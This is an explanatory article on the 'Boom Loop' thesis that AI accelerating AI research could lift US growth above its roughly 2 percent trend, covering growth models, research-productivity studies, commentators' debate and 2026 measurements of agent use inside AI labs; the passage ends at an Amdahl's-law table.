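# The "Boom Loop": whether AI that improves AI could lift economic growth above its long-run trend

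## GPT-5.3-Codex and the 2 percent growth trend

The "Boom Loop" is a proposed cycle in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which speeds up innovation in general and so raises economic growth. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, named the cycle and took the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex as a sign that it might be starting. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, through wars, a depression and several technological revolutions, and the Boom Loop would have to push growth above that rate.

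### What OpenAI claimed

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, which writes, runs and repairs programs over long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), caught the attention of growth writers by describing it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The phrase refers to the Codex team's use of early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment, and diagnose the results of tests and evaluations. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.3-Codex; OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) a month after its release.

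Most of the examples are the ordinary work of a software company. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns during training, and build applications for comparing the new model's behavior with that of older ones. Engineers used it to work on the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, and to help find bugs in how the harness presented context to the model. During the launch, Codex adjusted the number of graphics processors in use as traffic surged. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn of a conversation. The model wrote simple text classifiers to identify clarifying questions, happy and unhappy users, and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs, and produced a report.

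The model did help build an AI system, but saying it "built itself" would overstate its role. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* uses the word "helped" and attributes the claim to OpenAI, which seems about right. OpenAI did not claim that the model chose the research questions, designed its own architecture or ran its training without people. Early versions worked on later ones under the direction of researchers and engineers, and the release also drew on research projects that had run for months or years across the company.

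OpenAI ruled out a stronger reading on the same day. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety document for the release, states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's definition of that threshold, which is the equivalent of "a performant mid-career research engineer". So although the model helped to create itself, by OpenAI's own test it could not do the job of one of the people it was helping. Mowshowitz thinks the threshold is very high, and that a company whose AI could fully duplicate such an engineer would have little time before the next level.

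OpenAI also did not measure how much GPT-5.3-Codex sped up its own development. The February announcement describes "powerful acceleration" and researchers and engineers whose jobs felt fundamentally different from two months before. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was amazing to watch how much faster the team could ship the model by using it. These are impressions from people with a product to sell, though others have tried to measure speed-ups inside AI labs. The benchmark scores in the announcement are uneven. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of the command-line skills a coding agent needs, the score rose from 64.0 percent for the previous Codex model to 77.3 percent. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, it rose from 38.2 to 64.7 percent. On GDPval, a broader test of knowledge work in 44 occupations, the new model only matched GPT-5.2, at 70.9 percent.

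### The growth record

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is the usual rough measure of average living standards. It can rise because people work more, because they have more machines to work with, or because total factor productivity (TFP) increases. TFP is the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain. Economists often treat it as a measure of technology. This is a useful shorthand, but because TFP is a residual, it also includes anything else that changes how well an economy uses its workers and machines.

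Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, plots US GDP per person since 1870 on a logarithmic scale, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line. The line is nearly straight, with a slope of about 2 percent a year. TFP has grown a little more slowly, because part of the growth in income comes from having more capital per worker. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts average TFP growth at about 1.5 percent a year.

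Growth has not followed the trend exactly. It was lower during the Great Depression and recovered in the boom after the Second World War, which the Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* treats as catching up. Productivity growth in the advanced economies slowed about fifty years ago. In the United States it was strong again from 1996 to 2004, the years of the "new economy", and then weakened. The economist Robert Gordon regards that period as a temporary exception and expects growth to return, at best, to the lower rates of 1973 to 1996. On that reading, the personal computer and the internet together raised growth for eight years without changing the trend, which is a reason to be careful about predicting that the next digital technology will do more.

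GDP per person and TFP can also diverge. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that TFP grew nearly twice as fast in the 1930s as between 2000 and 2014. Output per person was low in the Depression largely because so many people had no work, and a fall in the amount of labor does not by itself lower TFP.

Small differences in these rates matter because growth compounds. An income that grows at rate g for n years is multiplied by (1 + g)^n. Over 30 years, 2 percent a year multiplies income by 1.8, 3 percent by 2.4, and 10 percent by 17. A $50,000 income would grow to about $91,000 at 2 percent and about $872,000 at 10 percent. Income doubles every 35 years at 2 percent and about every seven years at 10 percent. Even at 2 percent, people become about twenty times richer over 150 years.

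This steadiness is fairly recent. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent, though the early figures are much less reliable than the modern ones. Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Capital and technology could still build on each other, but the two alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

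### Why more research has not meant faster growth

US growth stayed near 2 percent even though Americans put 23 times as much effort into research in the 2000s as in the 1930s, by the measure Bloom and colleagues use. In the simplest growth models, which descend from a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a 23-fold increase should have raised growth from 2 percent to 46 percent.

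Economists usually resolve the puzzle with a modified idea production equation, a formula that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of technological progress:

growth of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, which in practice usually means TFP, and "growth of A" is its rate of increase per year.
- R is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
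- λ (lambda) captures how much extra effort adds at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes.
- β (beta) captures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 0, past discoveries make no difference to the growth that a given effort can produce. If it is positive, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder to get.

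Romer's simplest case is λ = 1 and β = 0. To see what happens when β is positive, suppose that growth is steady. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant too. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, which means that R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. The two cancel only if

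λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

and therefore

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R.

The constant θ has dropped out. So has the amount of research: what determines steady growth is how fast research effort grows.

If λ = 0.75, β = 1.5, and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, steady growth is 0.75/1.5 × 4 percent, or 2 percent. Over 35 years technology doubles, which makes further percentage gains harder by a factor of 2^1.5, about 2.8. Research effort quadruples in that time, which multiplies its effect by 4^0.75, also about 2.8. Society therefore needs four times the effort to keep growing at the same rate.

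In the equation, if research effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 4 percent a year, growth jumps from 2 percent to about 3.4 percent. But faster technological progress also makes research harder more quickly, so growth falls to about 2.5 percent after 25 years and eventually returns to 2 percent. Technology ends up about 41 percent more advanced than it would have been. With these values, research effort would have to rise by 20 percent every year to hold growth at 10 percent. This requirement is demanding for any theory of an AI-driven boom, because doubling researchers' productivity once would be a large achievement but would not change the long-run growth rate.

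Human research effort cannot meet that demand for long. The share of people who do research has a limit, and once it is reached, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Models of this kind, called semi-endogenous, therefore tie long-run growth to population growth and imply that economic growth will slow as population growth slows over this century. If so, 2 percent is a high estimate of growth without AI, and a moderate boost from AI might only keep growth from declining.

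Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that the theory explains the recent period, but it has rivals. A problem with nearly all such models is that growth stays steady only if some condition holds exactly. In Romer's model, β has to be zero, and a slight deviation makes growth either fade out or rise toward infinity. In the semi-endogenous model, the population has to grow at a constant rate. Pietro Peretto has built a model that avoids such conditions, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly. But Davidson points out that it implies more and more small firms per person, while many markets have become more concentrated.

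### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Whether β is positive is an empirical question. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as national investment in intellectual property, deflated by the earnings of college-educated men. They divided TFP growth in each decade by this effort to get "research productivity", which fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. It halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

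A figure for the whole economy could mislead, because research might be spreading over more and more products while the work on each one goes as well as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at particular fields, and found falling research productivity in almost all of them. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, a result that also appears in the version of the study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The table gives some of their 2017 estimates, which assume that λ is 1. The ranges for crops come from two versions of each estimate.

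| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | no estimate |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

In the row for chips, β is by far the smallest of the positive estimates, even though research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, and 7/35 is 0.2. Research productivity fell quickly because the industry advanced so fast, by adding many researchers, and not because progress became unusually hard per step. Since β varies this much between fields, an estimate for the whole economy is a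 poor guide to any one of them, including AI research. Research productivity also did not decline everywhere. It rose in one of the cotton estimates, and in two categories of cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

Bloom and colleagues infer the output of new ideas from growth, which is the weak point of this work. Asterisk illustrates the problem with seeds. Suppose breeders keep producing better varieties, but farmers don't buy them out of caution or ignorance. Yields stagnate while research spending rises, and a statistician concludes that the breeders have run out of ideas.

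Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two steps. They matched confidential US Census Bureau records on private employers from 1977 to 2021 to patents, to measure how well research spending turns into patents and how closely patents are associated with growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period. When a given firm increased its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by about 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent toward the end. The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster in the five years from 2012. The decline after the early 2000s was in the rest of firms' growth, the part that their own patents do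 not predict.

To test the objection that firms may be patenting increasingly trivial things, Fort and colleagues looked at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In the 2025 version of the study, according to Asterisk, firms produced three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977. Two other reservations are more serious. Many ideas never become patents, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these could be more important for growth and harder to find. They also stress that their estimates are not causal.

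The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both start from the fact that research spending has risen a great deal (threefold since 1977 in the Census data) while growth has not. But Bloom and colleagues measure ideas as percentage improvements, whereas Fort and colleagues count individual patents. As knowledge accumulates, a research dollar can yield more patents but less percentage growth. The idea production equation implies this if β is between 0 and 1 and each patent is one unit of A. A β of 3.4 is much harder to reconcile with the patent record. So the Census data are strong evidence against the view that corporate laboratories have become worse at inventing, but weaker evidence against the view that an economy needs ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

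If laboratories are still inventive, something must be keeping their inventions from raising growth as much as they used to. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may spill over less between firms than they once did. Research cited in Asterisk finds that less productive firms have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones, and that laggards no longer catch up with leaders, though nobody has a settled explanation for either. For the Boom Loop, this matters as much as the value of β. If Bloom and colleagues are right, AI has to supply research effort that keeps growing, and faster than human effort did. But even a large supply of new ideas could leave growth near 2 percent if Fort and colleagues are right, because those ideas would still have to spread through the same markets.

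## The Boom Loop argument and who made it

James Pethokoukis gave the Boom Loop its name, but other writers supplied much of the reasoning, most of it within about ten days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The argument has four links:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, because each better model helps to build the next one faster still.
3. Better AI speeds up innovation in the rest of the economy.
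4. Output per person leaves its 2 percent trend and grows faster.

A chain like this is weaker than it seems on a quick reading. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do should give the whole chain only about 41 percent. AI could still matter a great deal if part of the chain failed. Without the second link, AI research would run at a faster but steady pace, and growth could still be higher for some decades, as happens in the idea production equation after a one-off doubling of research effort. Without the third, AI companies would keep making better models while most other industries carried on as before.

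The economist Tyler Cowen and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued for the first two links. Pethokoukis wrote at length about the last two, mostly to explain why they might take hold only slowly.

### Cowen's arithmetic

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, describes the feedback in stages. AI systems are already capable coding assistants, and agents that run experiments, debug models and optimize chips with limited supervision are now emerging. Such systems then work on AI research itself, and each generation helps build the next one faster. He summarizes this as "Better AI begets better AI". The process leads to what he calls the Singularity, a period of growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. Growth models use the term more strictly, for a path on which the growth rate rises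 without limit in finite time.

Cowen had put numbers on the acceleration in February, in Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex less than two months after its previous Codex model. Cowen wrote that if, by the third update in a year, the next one takes only a month, the latter part of the year could bring six updates. The result depends on the numbers assumed, but he thought improvement might soon come five to ten times faster once AI did most of the programming.

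Cowen's example doesn't by itself produce a five- to tenfold increase. If updates arrive every two months in the first half of a year and every month in the second, the year has nine updates instead of six, and the pace has doubled by the end. Five times the original pace would mean an update every 12 days, and ten times would mean one every six days. Cowen's range fits better with an older baseline of one or two major models a year, from which monthly updates would be a six- to twelvefold increase. Each update could also bring a larger improvement than the last, but nobody can tell that from a count of releases, and a company can double the count by splitting one large update into two. The GPT-5.4 system card did follow after only a month, so the interval shrank at least once, as in Cowen's example, but that doesn't prove AI was improving twice as fast.

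The second link is so powerful in theory because shrinking intervals can add up to a finite time. If the first update takes two months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the intervals are 2 months, 1.8 months, 1.62 months and so on. However many there are, their sum stays below

2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months.

If the intervals between updates kept shrinking by a constant percentage, an unlimited number of updates would fit into less than two years. No real process can do this, so the pattern must end at some point, and the disagreement is about how soon.

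Cowen thought that various complications would limit the pace. One is that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need human guidance and assistance to improve themselves, which limits how fast they can improve. The limit depends on how much of the time people take. Suppose an update takes 60 days, including 12 days of human work that AI cannot shorten. Even if everything else became instantaneous, updates would still arrive at least 12 days apart, a fivefold speed-up at most. A tenfold speed-up would require the human part to take six days or less. Cowen's estimate is therefore compatible with this limit only if people account for no more than a tenth to a fifth of the time, or if AI learns to do some of the guiding as well. As long as the human part stays fixed, the loop speeds up AI progress once, and then the pace levels off.

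All of this concerns how fast AI improves. A model that improves five times faster adds nothing to economic output until people use it, so the five- to tenfold figure is not an estimate of economic growth and can't be compared with the 2 percent trend.

### A workforce of AI researchers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* discusses the first link in terms of staffing. Published on February 5, 2026, the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released, it forecasts that the large American AI labs will automate more and more of their research and engineering during 2026, and that within a year or two each lab's effective "workforce" will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. The great majority of these workers would be AI systems, which do not sleep or eat and become more capable every month. Longer hours could account for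 some of the increase, since an agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as long as about four people with 40-hour jobs.

Going from 5,000 workers to 500,000 would increase AI research effort a hundredfold. By comparison, research effort across the whole US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Because the additional workers would all be doing AI research, the forecast supports the first link but not yet the third.

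Even within AI research, progress would speed up by less than the workforce grows, because some of the work would be duplicated. If λ in the idea production equation is 0.75, a hundred times the effort produces roughly 32 times as much immediate progress, and if λ is 0.5, it produces ten times as much. λ might be lower for AI agents than for people, because thousands of copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas.

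The forecast also depends on what counts as a worker. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of the threshold of a mid-career research engineer. A hundred thousand agents that cannot do an engineer's whole job may still do a great deal of useful work, but they are not equivalent to a hundred thousand engineers, and the people who direct them and check their results would become the limit that Cowen describes. The threshold applied to one model in February, while the foundation's forecast was for the next year or two. The forecast is therefore a bet on future models, which the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could support only indirectly.

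A week later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) opened with that release. The foundation was careful to write that OpenAI "claims" the model helped to engineer itself, and it quoted the company's account of how Codex was changing its researchers' jobs. Part I appeared on the day of the announcement, so its forecast was not a reaction to the news, which counts in its favor. After that, however, the commentators relied on the same evidence, as Cowen also cited that week's releases as showing where AI was headed. His agreement with the foundation therefore adds little to the announcement itself, and OpenAI had not measured how much time its model saved.

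### Shumer's essay and Pethokoukis's reply

Matt Shumer, the founder and chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, made a more alarming version of the argument in "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that went viral after he published it on X in the second week of February. According to Pethokoukis's summary in the Faster, Please! issue *AI anxiety*, Shumer argued that AI had gone from a useful assistant to a general substitute for human thinking, that it now helped build better versions of itself, and that systems to rival most human expertise could arrive soon. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed that the pandemic was about to change everyone's life.

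According to NextDraft's *Frankenstein's Laptop*, Shumer had more time to think about the coming changes because he had handed some of his technical work to AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) recommended a "massively viral" post by a San Francisco developer, almost certainly Shumer's, but told people to read it "not to agree, but to see the psychology".

A software founder's experience at work is decent evidence that AI can take over programming, which gives some support to the first link. It is much weaker evidence about other occupations, because these models had improved most at programming. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had improved at command-line tasks but not at the broader knowledge work in GDPval. The comparison with the pandemic has a similar weakness, because a virus spreads whether or not anybody wants it, while a hospital has to buy an AI system, connect it to its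 records, satisfy its regulators and train its staff.

Pethokoukis replied on February 11, objecting first that adoption was slow. Fewer than one in five US business establishments had adopted AI. Earlier technologies had needed decades of reorganization, as when manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric power. Spending on such changes can lower measured output before raising it, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. He then argued that output would not explode even if AI advanced as quickly as the optimists assumed. Spending tends to shift toward services such as health care and education, where productivity grows slowly. Energy supply, regulatory approval and human decisions could also hold back everything that depends on them, a point he took from the economist Charles Jones.

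Another of his objections, which he credits to the economist Dietrich Vollrath, is that people in richer societies tend to take part of their gains as free time, through shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. If output per hour grew by 3 percent a year while hours worked per person fell by 1 percent, output per person would grow by about 2 percent, the same as the old trend. The fourth link would then fail, but people would be better off than the growth figures suggest. Whether this should count as a failure of the Boom Loop depends on whether one cares about GDP or about how well people live.

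All these objections apply to the third and fourth links. On the first two, Pethokoukis offered only a "reality check", citing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that human-level AI still needed one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Pethokoukis expected AI to be a powerful technology for the whole economy, and he thought Shumer's advice to start using the best AI tools right away was prudent. But his baseline was gradual reorganization, with no "sudden collapse or instant takeoff".

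### The Acela Corridor and San Francisco

In the month of the Boom Loop, Pethokoukis was also arguing for gradual change. He finds a cautious view among economists at large banks, government institutions and think tanks, and calls it the "Acela Corridor Consensus", after the fast train that links Boston, New York and Washington. In *How fast is transformative AI approaching?* (2026), he describes it as the view that generative AI is almost certainly an important general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, as they use electricity. But its supporters see no strong evidence that the technology is a radical break in history or soon will be.

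Members of the "San Francisco Consensus" expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, fairly soon. They agree about the scale of the change, but some expect a catastrophe while others are "super-optimists", as Pethokoukis (2026) calls them in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*.

The Boom Loop requires growth above 2 percent, which is more than a cautious economist might expect. But 3 or 4 percent would be enough, far less than many people in San Francisco have in mind.

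Pethokoukis tried to combine the two views in *The pause before the gale*, an issue of Faster, Please! published on February 6, the day after the GPT-5.3-Codex release. He began with an expert panel convened by The New York Times. The panel expected AI to spread gradually into office software, logistics and medical administration over about the next five years. Productivity would rise mainly in the minority of firms willing to rethink how they worked. Wages would lag behind productivity for many workers, and entry-level jobs might become scarcer, but there would be no mass unemployment. Pethokoukis likened this to a mild version of the "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialization in Britain when output grew but ordinary wages hardly rose.

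He accepted this as a plausible picture of the next few years, but called it "a bridge, not the destination". He expected something better afterward because of a Morgan Stanley research note. As he reads it, the gains from AI may be about to shift from capital deepening, in which companies invest in more equipment, to faster growth in total factor productivity. Such a shift would be evidence for the third link, because the economy would be producing more from the same labor and capital.

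Part of the evidence Pethokoukis passes on is the "task horizon" calculated by the AI evaluator METR, which had been doubling about every seven months. He describes it as the time an AI system can work coherently on its own, but METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people and finds the length at which AI succeeds about half the time. Doubling every seven months more than triples the horizon each year. This is very fast, but a constant doubling time is not a sign that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. If it were, the doubling time should get shorter, unless progress was becoming harder at the same rate.

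Morgan Stanley's growth estimate was much more modest. It projected that AI investment, including its productivity benefits, would add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to annual US GDP growth in 2026–27. Over two years, that would make the economy less than 1 percent larger than it would otherwise be. The bank called the effect significant but perhaps smaller than one might expect from what companies were spending. It expected the productivity benefits to rise, since only about 10 percent of firms reported using AI regularly in late 2025, but it also observed that AI was improving faster than people and companies could learn to use it.

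Pethokoukis expected productivity and wage gains "at 1990s levels and beyond" on the far side of the bridge, along with quicker drug discovery and excellent AI tutors. If AI only repeated the 1990s boom, growth would rise for a few years and then fall back, as it did after 2004, and the fourth link would hold only temporarily. A real departure from the trend would require gains beyond those of the 1990s, and he did not say how much larger he expected them to be.

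Later that month, Pethokoukis (2026) was still pushing back against the more dramatic predictions, telling readers in *The end of work?* to "get a grip" over fears that AI would wipe out white-collar jobs. He wrote that AI would be the central issue of the 2028 presidential election if it automated most office tasks within 18 months, or if people began to sense that self-improving systems were slipping beyond human oversight. He expected AI to be an inescapable issue even if neither happened.

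### From May to August 2026

Over the following months Pethokoukis became readier to believe that AI was speeding up its own development, but he kept his doubts about the economic effects. His subtitle on May 7 was "The evidence for recursive AI self-improvement is real. So are the bottlenecks". In February he had kept in mind Hassabis's view that AI still needed a breakthrough or two, but in May he described a loop for which "No single 'Eureka!' breakthrough is required". These don't strictly conflict, since Hassabis was talking about reaching human-level AI and Pethokoukis about the process of improvement, but the emphasis had clearly shifted. He now asked whether policymakers in Washington had to reckon with the Singularity.

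Two weeks later he returned to moderate numbers in the Faster, Please! issue *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*, relying on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of more than 500 economists, AI professionals, other experts and members of the public. Economists and AI professionals both considered moderate AI progress the most likely scenario, at about 47 percent. In that scenario, economists expected GDP growth of around 2.5 percent in the near term and 2.8 percent by midcentury. If the population grew by half a percent a year, this would mean growth of 2 to 2.3 percent per person, so there would be hardly any Boom Loop.

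In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected long-run growth of about 3.5 percent and AI experts just over 5 percent. Pethokoukis called this perhaps transformative but not "science-fictional", and pointed out that US growth averaged 4 percent in the second half of the 1990s. He seems to undersell 5 percent growth. Five years at 4 percent make an economy about 22 percent larger, while 25 years at 5 percent make it 3.4 times as large. Even with the population growing by 1 percent a year, 5 percent GDP growth would mean about 4 percent per person, which is twice the trend and would clearly count as a success by the standard of the Boom Loop.

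In that piece, he argued mainly against the idea of explosive growth. He cited the economist Benjamin Jones, who observed that growth of 30 percent a year would double living standards every 2.5 years and make society a thousand times richer in 25. (The exact figures are about 2.6 years and 700 times, but the point holds.) At that rate, jobs, skills and whole industries would become obsolete before people could retrain. Pethokoukis conceded that this time might be different and that a few of the experts in the survey forecast double-digit growth. But he repeated nearly all of his February objections and applied them even to a superintelligence, which "wouldn't necessarily repeal economics".

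In July he applied the same objection to AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario AI 2027 imagined a race between the United States and China toward superintelligence. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found its economic argument poor even for a reader who accepted the technological one. He half-seriously proposed that one absurd premise should discredit a whole scenario. That seems too strict, because a scenario that is wrong about economic growth may still be right about AI research. The first two links don't depend on the last two, unless the AI companies need the growth to pay for more chips. The rule does make sense for policy recommendations that depend on the growth.

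A week later, on July 22, Pethokoukis placed himself inside the Acela Corridor "both geographically and intellectually", since he works at a policy research organization in Washington. He wrote that he therefore constantly looks for evidence that its consensus is too cautious. He thought the latest evidence pointed toward continuous improvement in AI with considerable upside, though he wasn't sure that any single item settled the matter. This probably best explains how he can name a Boom Loop and argue for gradual change in the same month. He expects gradual change but thinks his own side may be underrating the possibility of a loop.

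At the end of July, Pethokoukis considered whether AI research itself might slow down. According to the summary in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he had been deeply skeptical that governments would do much to delay AI, given its promise, American political polarization and competition with China. He also did not expect companies to slow down on their own, since each has profits to lose. But more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". The letter, warnings from chief executives, local opposition to data centers and a hack involving OpenAI made him wonder whether fear of self-improving AI might cause a slowdown after all.

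He thought deliberate delay might also explain why forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Kalshi kept pushing back the arrival of human-level AI, despite continuing news of rapid progress. Forecasters may have already allowed for such delay. They may equally have doubted that the latest advances would lead to human-level AI as soon as the headlines implied, and nobody can tell which from the dates alone.

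## How much AI speeds up AI research

By November 2026, the evidence on the first link of the Boom Loop was better than what the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had offered. OpenAI had estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help, Anthropic had published several measures of its own, and METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is uncertain and well below what some of the labs' own staff report, but it suggests that the first link holds.

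### Which steps AI can do

To improve an AI model, researchers start with an idea, write code to try it out, run experiments, and study the results. If the idea works, they build it into a large training run, which somebody has to watch for faults. They also need evaluations, the tests that show whether a model has improved, and serving code, which delivers the finished model's answers to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

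Agents have taken on the most work in the middle of this process. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used them mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using agents more for coding and for other tasks, especially monitoring runs and giving technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

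High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text that agents produced. This measure probably understates their role in planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a program may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

How much AI helps with evaluations depends on whether the job is to run a test or to invent one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR on work relevant to AI research, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), found none useful. The models also did worse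 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need judgment, which is hard to train. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answer at once. A computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is useful.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion about whole projects, but it uses a small sample and presents its findings as tentative. The researchers were already known for their position on recursive self-improvement, and they recruited some collaborators who did not share it.

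### OpenAI's estimates of finished tasks

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern can still fail often, and OpenAI has published estimates of its failure rate.

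In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI classifier estimates how long a person would have needed for each task that researchers gave to agents, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It then updated the method for its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed without human intervention 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

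The agents' success depended at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These rates don't isolate improvement in the models, as OpenAI acknowledges, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The same agent will succeed more often if researchers learn which tasks it does well, and less often if they give it more ambitious ones. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably inflates the rates, since agents do best on work that is easy to check.

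A success rate also doesn't directly measure how much faster researchers work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and a failed attempt saves no work. The task then takes about 2.6 hours on average at a success rate of 23 percent and just under 2 hours at 46 percent, so the researcher works about 1.1 times as fast as without AI at the lower rate and 1.5 times as fast at the higher one. If monitoring and serving tasks also took three hours, the speed-up would be about 3 for monitoring and 1.2 for serving code. These estimates are too low where a researcher can rescue a failed attempt. In the September data, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The estimates are too high where a researcher accepts bad work without noticing.

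OpenAI's usage figures are more dramatic. By mid-August its research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Emberson fitted a trend to this growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. These figures fit the Foundation for American Innovation's forecast of a growing AI workforce. But running time and spending are inputs and don't measure how much research gets done. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total, and a switch to a more expensive model raises the bill even if the researcher gets no more done.

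### The arithmetic of partial automation

When AI speeds up only some of the steps, the others limit the gain. Let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up and s the number of times faster that part becomes. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the part that AI leaves alone, plus p/s for the rest. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 80 percent of the work becomes ten times faster, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it was, which makes the whole about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, the remaining 20 percent would keep the whole from going more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Cowen ran into the same limit with human guidance.

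| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | That part ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

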